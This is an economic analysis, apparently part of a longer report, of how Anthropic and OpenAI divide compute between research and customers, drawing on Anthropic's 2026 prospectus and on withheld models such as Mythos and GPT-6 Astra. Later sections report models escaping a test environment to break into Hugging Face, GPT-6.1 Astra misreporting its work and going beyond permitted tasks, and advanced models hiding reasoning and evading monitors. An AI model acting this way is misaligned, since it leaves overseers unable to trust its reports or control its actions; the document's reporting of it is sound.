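Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how much money a developer would lose if it stopped selling. The company published its prospectus for a share sale on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.95 billion on compute. Customers who pay by usage supplied about 80% of the revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026).

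### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic calls its compute a single, shared resource and does not disclose how much goes to each use. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimated the split from other figures in the accounts. The estimate for free access is an upper limit, so the estimate for training, research and internal use is a lower limit.

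| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | 14 times |
| All compute | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) | 2.3 times |
| Free access, at most | $0.12bn (5%) | $0.64bn (7%) | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn (51%) | $5.93bn (66%) | 4.9 times |
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving paying customers | $1.14 | $6.84 | 6 times |

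Anthropic's spending on compute rose by $6.6 billion in a year. About 72% of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and about 21% to paying customers. Spending on compute for customers still more than doubled. This pattern resembles the logarithmic case in the allocation model, where research takes a growing share as total compute grows, but ordinary work also expands.

Paid and free use of Claude together took at most 34% of Anthropic's compute, which is also close to Dylan Patel's estimate that developers use about 40% of their compute for inference.

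Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, which supports the crowding-out argument. Its prospectus says that customer demand has consistently exceeded the available compute, as The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports. Anthropic chose to do research with compute it could have used to serve those customers. If it had moved $500 million of that compute to them and earned the average $6.84 on each dollar, revenue would have risen by $3.4 billion, and the half-year's operating loss of $693 million would have become a profit of about $2.7 billion.

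The free access is harder to explain, because the compute it used would have brought in up to $4.4 billion if sold at the average rate. Anthropic may expect free users to become paying ones, or value them for other reasons, but it turned away paying customers while serving others for free, so it was not simply allocating compute to whoever would pay the most.

### What the research would have to be worth

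Given these figures, the allocation model estimates how much Anthropic would have to value research. At the best split, a = p × R, where p is now the revenue from a dollar of compute spent on customers and R is spending on research.

The implied value of research, a, was about $1.4 billion (1.14 × $1.20 billion) in the first half of 2025 and about $41 billion (6.84 × $5.93 billion) a year later. It rose about thirtyfold while the price of ordinary work rose sixfold, as the crowding-out argument predicts.

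At a = $41 billion, each doubling of research compute would be worth about $28 billion over the half-year, more than the company's revenue. That amount is not absurd for this company, since it would be less than 2% of Anthropic's value. Reports before the share sale put that value at $1.5–2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

The calculation assumes that Anthropic chose the best split, so it is not evidence that Anthropic did. It also counts all $5.93 billion of compute as research. Some of that compute ran Claude for Anthropic's own staff, and staff outside research also use AI agents heavily. The accounts do not separate ordinary work, such as drafting contracts for Anthropic's lawyers, from experiments.

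### The cost of making the product

Much of Anthropic's research spending is also a cost of making what it sells. A leading model keeps its lead for only about seven weeks, so a developer that stopped training new models would soon have nothing it could sell at current prices.

Anthropic's rapid growth makes its research spending look larger, relative to the cost of serving customers, than it would in a mature business. The company pays to develop a model months before the model earns anything, and by then sales have multiplied. It would be fairer to compare the cost of serving customers in early 2026 with the cost of developing the models they were using.

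If those models came out of the research done a year earlier, they cost $1.2 billion to develop. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion, or 66% of the combined cost. A six-month lag is perhaps more realistic. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and about $5 billion of that fell in the second half. If research took 59% of the $5 billion, midway between the shares in the table, it cost $2.9 billion, and serving customers made up 45% of the combined cost. On either assumption, serving customers accounts for a much larger share than 27%.

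The company could still have chosen to spend less on the next model. But one would expect a high research share from a company that intends to sell much more next year. For a while, a software company planning to withdraw from its market might show the same figures as one planning to take it over.

Existing customers are also a reason to keep selling. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Even if that growth slowed sharply, turning a customer away would cost Anthropic far more than the immediate sale. Two customers supplied about a fifth of its revenue in the first half, NDTV Profit reports, so losing either would hurt immediately.

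### What the last dollar earns

The $6.84 is an average, and the next dollar spent might have earned less. Customers Anthropic has not yet served may want cheaper models or be willing to pay less, and subscribers on a fixed monthly fee pay nothing extra when they use Claude more. If the next dollar would have earned only $2, the implied value of research falls from $41 billion to $12 billion.

The quarterly accounts give a rough idea of how the return changes as compute grows. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) puts compute costs at $5.6 billion in the second quarter. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

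| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Extra revenue per extra dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $3.3bn | $1.40 | – |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.10 | $3.00 |
| Third | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.70 | $1.30 |

Anthropic spent $4.3 billion more on compute in the third quarter than in the second, and its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. If each extra dollar of compute used to serve customers had still earned the average of $6.84, about $0.8 billion of compute would have been enough to earn that extra revenue. Either Anthropic used more than four fifths of the extra compute for something else, or sales to additional customers earned much less than the average per dollar of compute.

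The price of compute explains part of the fall. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute that quarter under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts, so it got fewer chips for its money. For the same reason, customers' and researchers' shares of compute spending may differ from their shares of chips. It is unclear which group used the expensive ones.

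A company that pays a premium for more chips must think the last chip is worth at least that price. Additional compute was therefore worth much more to Anthropic than the long-term rent, and the company told investors that it expected to use more short-term compute. It first responded to the shortage by buying more compute, which let it postpone some of the choice between serving customers and doing research.

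Demand may have weakened too. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising by about 140% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's models and to a strong rival from OpenAI. If that is right, compute was not the only limit on sales, and better models would have increased sales more than extra chips would. The heavy spending on research would also be easier to justify on purely commercial grounds.

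### Chips ordered long in advance

Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Downing, so it would have ordered most of its compute for early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue at the time was less than $1.2 billion per half-year. Few companies would have ordered enough chips then to serve 14 times the revenue.

This explains why Anthropic was short of compute, but not why customers got only a quarter of what it had, because the company can move chips between uses after they arrive. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic manages its capacity as one pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive. In a video for investors, quoted by Willison, the company says it both trains and serves Claude on all four major families of chips.

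Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of the chips at Project Rainier, a very large Amazon data centre spread over three states, ran Claude for users. Anthropic used some of the chips for training runs in the evening and paused the runs during the day, when users sent more requests. The ChinaTalk reader thought that research and customers do not compete for chips hour by hour, but at Rainier they did, and customers had priority.

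Rainier can't have been typical of Anthropic's compute as a whole, since most of the company's compute spending in the following months went to training, research and internal use. Chips are also not fully interchangeable. A large training run needs many thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, while a customer's request can go to any site with a free machine. The filing doesn't show how much compute Anthropic could move between the two in a given month.

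Long contracts change the cost of using chips for research instead of selling their capacity. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that, according to a September draft of the prospectus, about 80% of Anthropic's $518 billion in commitments either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not it used the capacity. If its spending with Google falls short of its commitment, it pays Google the difference. Once Anthropic has signed such a contract, it saves nothing by leaving a chip idle, and using the chip for research costs it only the revenue it could have earned by selling that capacity. However, Anthropic can cancel most of its spending with Elon Musk's xAI at 90 days' notice.

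### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments by 30 September 2026, CNN Chile reports. At its early 2026 rate of spending, this would have paid for all its training, research and internal use for about 11 years. A company with that much money does not need to serve customers next month to keep its researchers supplied with chips.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger. It had committed $895.4 billion to compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months and $447.5 billion due before December 2030. If it spent all its cash and investments on the $447.5 billion, it would still have to find about $316 billion, or roughly $75 billion a year, in addition to salaries and other expenses. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year.

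Anthropic could raise some of the difference from investors. Before the share sale, Hindustan Times reported that it could bring in as much as $100 billion. Demand was strong enough for the company to price its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70–78, according to Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*. But $100 billion would cover less than a third of the difference, and buyers of the shares had just read a prospectus showing growing sales. Anthropic has committed to a scale of compute that only a very large business serving customers, or extremely patient investors, could pay for. Because the contracts are hard to undo, this commitment is stronger evidence for the market-demand argument than the split of compute is for the opposite one.

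The contracts also fit the reinvestment argument, in which a developer sells work today to afford more chips for research later.

### Recursive self-improvement in the prospectus

thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If so, research would be worth far more to the company than its effect on next year's sales, and the high value implied by the allocation model would be easier to believe.

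Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* does use the phrase, for a future stage that the company has not reached and does not consider inevitable.

News reports on the prospectus describe a more cautious document than thezvi does. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus lists recursive self-improvement among the dangers to the business. Models could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic states in the November amendment that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

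These passages are compatible with thezvi's reading, since a company can believe that its future depends on something and also warn investors that it is dangerous. But lawyers write risk sections to protect the company from lawsuits, and these sections routinely warn that rivals might succeed first. The warning shows that Anthropic thinks a rival's success would hurt it. It does not show that Anthropic plans to move compute away from customers, and the rest of the prospectus describes its efforts to win more of them.

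### Other developers

OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so there is no comparable prospectus. The best substitute is Epoch AI's estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $2 billion on running models for users and $5 billion on research and development. That puts the share spent on users at 29%, close to Anthropic's share in early 2026. OpenAI's figure includes spending on the many people who use ChatGPT without paying, so the share for paying customers was lower. The estimate is two years old and rests on press reports, and OpenAI's revenue has grown a great deal since.

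OpenAI has been more open about how it rations compute. In February 2025, Sam Altman said the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models, and released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers paying $200 a month. That August, after the launch of GPT-5, he published an order of priority for the next few months. Paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by businesses that already connected their software to OpenAI's models, then free users, and finally new demand from businesses. Altman's list left out research, so it does not show whether OpenAI was protecting its experiments from the shortage.

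The order still matters for ordinary jobs, because the businesses most likely to automate whole tasks are those that connect to a model directly, and new customers of this kind had the lowest priority. An insurance company that wanted to automate its claims processing that autumn might have had to wait while students went on using ChatGPT for free.

Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions in the same month and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Limits like these are weak evidence that research crowds out paying work. A subscriber on a fixed fee who runs Claude all day costs the company money, so Anthropic would have reason to set limits even if it did no research.

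Companies that own chips and train their own models have more clearly chosen to sell computing capacity rather than keep it all for research. Rijo reports that Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with cloud capacity worth about $121.3 billion, although Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic and could use the chips itself. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, has signed similar agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. If either company had thought research on its own models was worth more than any rent, it would have kept the chips.

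Google's decision is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google has invested in Anthropic and gains if Anthropic does well. SpaceX may have concluded that its own models were too far behind for extra research to be worthwhile, which fits Patel's reasoning about companies with large data centres and few customers. The chips then go to a developer that uses two thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work, so the deal may increase research across the industry even though SpaceX appears to have chosen sales over research.

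### Chips outside the leading developers

A developer's choice between using compute for its own research and using it for ordinary jobs applies only to the compute it controls. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's total compute at the end of 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. If that was 20% of the world's stock, the starting share in Epoch AI's illustration, the world had about 15 million, and more than 7 million of those were outside the five largest developers.

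Suppose the five companies used 45% of the world's chips, or about 6.6 million, and used a third of those to serve customers, as Anthropic did. If all five stopped serving customers at once, ordinary work would lose about 2.2 million chips, or 15% of the world's stock. At the token approach's estimate of 0.3 chips per worker, the chips outside the five could in principle do the standard desk work of about 25 million people. But that estimate rests largely on guesses, and most of those chips are already used for other things, such as choosing which advertisements and videos people see. If a tenth of them were available, they could do the work of about 2.5 million people.

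The owners could run open-weight models or their own on them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, resell Claude and develop competing models. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from the market, all three could immediately offer its customers one of their own models through existing contracts and sales teams.

However, Epoch AI's finding describes the end of 2025, and the developers have signed more contracts since. At Patel's price of $10–15 million a megawatt, the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes within a year would rent about 5–7 gigawatts. At the 900 chips per megawatt implied by OpenAI's figures, that is 4–6 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.19 million at the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because some of the money pays for buildings and equipment that Anthropic will use for many years, and because newer chips do more work per megawatt. The world's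 stock of chips is growing too.

Most of Anthropic's compute contracts run for years and cannot be cancelled. If it later stopped automating ordinary work, it would keep paying for the chips and use them for research, so banks and insurance companies could not rent them unless Anthropic chose to sublet. The more of the world's compute the leading developers reserve in advance, the less the remaining suppliers could make up the shortfall if those developers kept it for themselves.

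## What developers have done with their strongest models

Ordinary businesses can automate work only with models that developers let them use. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models at or near the top of what they could build, citing safety. A shortage of compute or a wish to stay ahead of rivals could have led to similar decisions, so outsiders have to judge the motive from what the companies did.

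### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, offered it only to selected partners through a programme named Project Glasswing, and set no date for a wider release. It gave safety as the reason for restricting access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. Anthropic's own staff already had the model by March, when they answered the survey about how much it increased their output.

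Some observers doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to offer a model as large as Mythos to everyone, but they were guessing at its size. One rumour put it at 10 trillion parameters (weights). The rumour drew on Elon Musk's statement that xAI was training a model of that size and on Nvidia's tests of how fast its new chips could train one, neither of which was about Mythos.

In the same week, OpenAI told investors in a memo that its early and aggressive spending on data centres gave it a critical edge over Anthropic. The Decoder, citing a Bloomberg report on the memo, thinks OpenAI was probably responding to Mythos. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI did use about 46% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. But the memo was meant to persuade investors, and that week OpenAI also paused a data-centre project in Britain, blaming energy costs and regulation. OpenAI's lead in compute would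 not explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos.

The price is better evidence of a shortage. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at $125 per million output tokens, about three times the $40 that Anthropic and OpenAI charged for their top public models in November. This suggests that the model is expensive to run. However, a company that was only short of chips could have sold the model at that price to anyone willing to pay. Anthropic also chose its customers, which suggests that it cared what they would do with the model. Parekh calls the arrangement a "velvet rope" for cybersecurity.

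Anthropic may have restricted Mythos both for safety and because it lacked the chips to serve it widely. A company with that shortage gives up little revenue by restricting a model, so the case is weak evidence of how much money Anthropic would sacrifice to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

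OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. In a separate test on 20 known flaws, it found and used two more that nobody had reported.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra entirely for some weeks. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying the release had slipped because "everything was paused". On 3 September, OpenAI released the model to customers in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and businesses that connect directly to OpenAI's models were due to get it within days.

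After that, OpenAI withheld only the most advanced cyber functions. It gave them to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and planned to admit more defenders later. An insurer that wanted to automate its claims processing would have little use for those functions. The restriction delayed most ordinary work by some weeks.

OpenAI also restricted its own use. It stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, and delayed a large training run until 28 August. A company that wanted to keep Astra for its own research would have had little reason to do this. These pauses are the best evidence in any of the three cases that safety was a real motive, although OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation.

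Safety measures can change how a developer divides its compute. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), separate systems now monitor all customer use of Astra that involves tools, such as a browser or a company's files, at "significant compute cost". If this monitoring added 20% to the compute behind each unit of work sold, a unit of compute in the allocation model's starting case would bring in $0.83 million instead of $1 million, and research would get 72 units instead of 60.

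OpenAI monitors its internal use in a similar way, but this does not restore the original split if returns are logarithmic. Losing a fixed fraction of research compute then lowers the developer's returns by the same amount however much compute it uses for research, so the value of the next unit stays the same. Charging customers for the monitoring would restore the original split.

OpenAI warned that the monitors might also stop legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, including ones an agent has been working on for a long time. When a business connects to the model directly, a flagged task stops. An insurer that runs claims through an agent overnight would need someone to handle the stopped cases in the morning, which makes the service less valuable to it.

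### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not do so, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had been more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in the company's tests. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

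No customer got GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its models to be safe for internal use too, but had "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. This implies a lower bar for internal use, so OpenAI's researchers might be able to use a model that customers cannot. It is unclear whether they kept using Astra. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

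Safety and product quality are hard to separate here. A bank that lets an agent reconcile its accounts needs an accurate report of what the agent changed. A model that misreports its work is both dangerous and a poor product, and OpenAI might have withheld it only because it was a poor product. However, the announcement came a day before the company's developer conference, when it would presumably have preferred to present a new flagship.

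OpenAI sold a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI claims that Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at coding, operating a computer and professional work. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's prices. Customers who wanted a stronger model could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI denied them only whatever improvement it would have brought.

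The cheaper model may matter more for ordinary jobs. In the toy model of cognitive work, standard desk work takes about 1 million tokens for each hour of human work. If these were all output tokens, an hour's work would cost $50 with GPT-6 Astra and $10 with GPT-6.1 Sol. An employer paying a clerk $15 an hour would replace the clerk with Sol, if it could do the job, but not with Astra. The token figure is mostly a guess, but the example shows how a developer could withhold its best model and still automate more ordinary work.

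Selling the smaller model might also cost the developer little revenue. If Sol uses a fifth as much compute per token, the developer earns the same per chip with either model, as long as there are enough buyers. When compute limits sales, revenue per chip matters more than the price of a token.

On 17 November, 50 days after the shelving, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and directly to businesses. It charges $8 and $40 for the model, a fifth less than for GPT-6 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI claims the model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

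### Safety, shortage or advantage

The three motives can all start with a model that most customers can't buy, but they should lead a developer to behave differently afterwards.

| | Safety | Shortage of compute | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model first | Organisations that can test it or defend against it | Customers who pay the most per chip | The developer's own product teams |
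| The developer's own use | Restricted too | Continues where it is most valuable | Continues freely |
| What the developer sells in the meantime | An older model, or the new one without its dangerous functions | A smaller model that uses less compute | Products that run on the withheld model |
| What ends the restriction | Better safeguards or test results | More chips, or a cheaper version | Rivals catching up |

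GPT-6 Astra fits the safety motive in every row of the table. For Mythos, the choice of partners suggests a safety motive, but the price suggests a chip shortage. GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because a developer would sell a smaller model in the meantime whether it was worried about safety or short of chips. But if OpenAI had been short of chips, releasing a stronger model seven weeks later at a lower price would be odd.

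These signs are not conclusive, since a developer can have several motives. Early access can be a favour to an important customer as well as a safety test, and a developer that wanted to keep a model to itself would probably still give the government a copy. Internal records of how much compute the withheld model used and who used it would be better evidence.

### Selling products instead of models

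A July 2026 Big Technology article argues that a developer with a narrow lead should keep its newest model and sell products built on it. The article predicts there may be five, six or seven companies at the top, because Chinese developers give away strong models and Google, Meta and SpaceX can compete without needing an early profit. Many people had expected one or two companies to reach very capable AI first and sell it at a large markup. Competition lowers the price of access to a model, so the profits go to whoever has the best products or owns the compute to run them.

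Established software companies would be vulnerable because old products and slow organisations hold them back. They could use the best model to catch up if it were on sale to everyone, but would have to compete using an older one if its developer kept it. The article cites Claude Code, Claude Design and a ChatGPT application with Codex built in as signs that Anthropic and OpenAI are already moving from models to products.

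Sam Altman rejected the idea in an interview the same week, but he had a commercial reason to do so, because software companies would hesitate to build on a model that OpenAI might take away. OpenAI's later releases are better evidence, and so far they are consistent with what he said. The company sold both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to other companies' developers. It also built its own products on Astra, including always-on agents called dots, which OpenAI (2026) added to the model's safety documentation on 29 September, but competitors could build on the same model.

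Prices have fallen, as the article expected. In *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, Mills (2026) described a September price war among developers that might reduce their margins but was also increasing demand. Developers have less reason to sell access if their margins shrink, though higher demand makes selling it more attractive.

The proposed strategy also has a weakness when the lead is narrow. The leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks, which is little time to build a product and persuade companies to adopt it. A software company that lost access to OpenAI's best model could buy a similar one from Anthropic or Google. Withholding the model would give OpenAI's products a lasting advantage only if its rivals withheld theirs too, or if customers found it hard to switch to other products.

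### The debate among employees

Mills's *Scoop* (Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, some want to stop training new ones, and others still think researchers can solve the problem.

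The main worry is whether developers can control these models. Developers train models partly by rewarding success, and more capable models have become better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it.

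OpenAI's public documents support part of this account. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than an earlier model to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. But OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. The Axios sources are anonymous, and a couple of dozen people are too few to show how common their view is at either company.

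An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Researchers warned that even internal testing and use carry risks, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

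If companies followed the advice to keep strong models internal, their own researchers would use the best model while customers used something weaker. This is much like the outcome predicted in the crowding-out argument, but it would happen for a different reason. One proposal would let outsiders benefit through products for businesses, science and mathematics without giving them the full model. This resembles Big Technology's strategy, although the people proposing it are worried about safety.

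Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This makes sense only if they thought releasing the models would be more profitable than keeping them. People inside the companies, who presumably know more about the value of internal research than outsiders, seem to think the commercial pressure is to sell. This evidence is only indirect, because the employees were talking about danger rather than how to divide compute.

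Parekh suggests that insiders see AI differently partly because they use much more of it. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, worth about $1,250 at the top public price. A customer who used the full allowance of a $200-a-month subscription would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. The comparison leaves out businesses that pay by usage, which can buy as much as they can afford.

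Representative Greg Casar called on Democrats to make oversight of AI developers a priority, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time that morning, though the article may not have been the cause.

### What might change with a much stronger system

The most capable models OpenAI has announced have usually reached customers within weeks or months. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra even though its president, Greg Brockman, said at the release that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The later GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила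 флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A developer that saw research as far more valuable than sales would have had good reason to keep that model from its rivals. InfoCity also reports that OpenAI's staff use the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as their standard model.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the crowding-out argument, but only at today's level of capability and only for models that companies chose to announce. The Axios sources say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. Outsiders cannot tell how long these models will stay internal or how much compute they use.

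A developer can also profit from a model without selling it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians have worked on for more than 150 years. Mathematicians are still debating what the proof achieved, according to Parekh, but the announcement was good publicity for Anthropic. A developer with a much stronger system could sell discoveries such as drug designs without ever giving customers access to the model.

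OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra quickly because few ordinary jobs need its most dangerous functions. That would be harder with a system that was dangerous because it was good at AI research. Such a system would need to write code, plan long projects and check its own work. Businesses want those abilities too, so removing them would make the product much less useful. The developer would have to sell the whole system under close monitoring, or keep it and sell a weaker one.

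Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. If a much stronger system failed the tests that GPT-6 Astra passed, safety rules could keep it inside the company even if its owner wanted to sell it. The developer's researchers could keep using it if the rules for internal use were less strict than those for release. Under a pause like the one OpenAI imposed in August, research would stop too, and the developer could use the idle chips to serve customers with older models.

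## What AI researchers and scenario writers expect

AI researchers disagree about whether a developer would sell a system that could do much of their own work, though more expect the company to keep it than to release it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, about one in seven of the 182 people they invited, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

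Seven of the 25 interviewees had published on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight had taken part in workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked for other companies or nonprofits.

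### What the researchers predicted

The interviewer asked interviewees to suppose that AI systems could significantly accelerate AI research, then asked whether organisations would release these systems or keep them internal, and whether they would use them to make money or to do research. The interviewer did not ask about ordinary jobs.

Of the 25 researchers, 20 addressed the question clearly. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. Three of those six expected the answer to vary by company, since Meta, for example, has had a more open culture than OpenAI. Field and colleagues got these counts by giving each anonymised transcript to a separate copy of Claude, which classified the researcher's position.

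The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, reporting that 17 of the 25 expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Field and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the two counts probably measure different things. Someone who expects a company to sell a weakened version and keep the full model could agree that companies will reserve their best systems without expecting them to release nothing. This cannot explain the whole difference. The ten who expected internal use and the six who thought it would depend make only 16, so at least one of the 17 must have expected public release or taken no clear position. The count of ten out of 20 is safer to use because the paper shows where it came from.

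### Their reasons

Severin Field sorted the researchers' reasons into categories after reading the transcripts.

| Reason | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the model internal** | |
| Selling it would help competitors | 12 |
| Compute is limited | 10 |
| Others could misuse or copy it | 6 |
| **For releasing it** | |
| Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Governments would intervene | 7 |
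| Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | 6 |
| Customers have specialist knowledge that developers lack | 4 |
| Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

These figures count how often a reason came up, not how many people it persuaded. The need for revenue came up in ten interviews, but only four researchers predicted public release, so at least six people recognised the financial pressure without clearly expecting it to lead to release.

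The researchers who mentioned limited compute were making the crowding-out argument informally. One of them suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries, or $10 per dollar. By Downing's estimates, Anthropic was then earning about $1.14 for each dollar of compute it spent on paying customers, so research would have looked almost nine times as valuable. A year later, paying customers brought in $6.84 per dollar. If the researcher's ratio had stayed the same, research would have been worth only about one and a half times as much.

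The illustration also leaves out the compute that AI researchers need for their experiments. An AI worker saves a salary only if the company would otherwise have hired someone. A company might pay a million dollars for one more excellent researcher, but it would never have hired 100,000 of them, so the last of 100,000 AI researchers would be worth much less than the first.

A startup founder thought people overestimate the chance that companies will keep their models secret. Companies have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year, and investors want to see revenue growing. Rent puts the same pressure on the developer in the allocation model.

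Government action is a more ambiguous reason to expect wider access, because an agency could get a system without any employer getting it. One researcher at a frontier company thought the FBI would raid a developer that kept such a system to itself, while others expected the government to demand tests, disclosure and access for its own agencies. The interviewees generally called a model "internal" if the public did not have it, so a company could share its model with the government and still fit their prediction.

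The argument about specialist knowledge is the most relevant to ordinary work, although it came up in only four interviews. A frontier-company researcher said that AI developers know far less about every field except their own, so they have a strong incentive to trade with other businesses instead of automating everything themselves. An insurer, for example, knows which claims are suspicious and which mistakes its regulator will punish. If the insurer can earn much more from the model than the developer could by entering the insurance business, it can pay more for compute.

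### How much weight the interviews can bear

The sample was not random. People who had written about recursive self-improvement or had ties to the AI safety community were more likely to be invited, and probably more likely to accept. Field also categorized the reasons alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have categorized them the same way.

Where people worked seems to have affected their views. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some interviewees pointed out that people who believe strongly in rapid progress tend to join these companies. A professor in China described Chinese developers as more interested in applications and making money than in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. One person's impression is weak evidence,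 but if it is right, some Chinese developers might keep selling models after American developers stopped.

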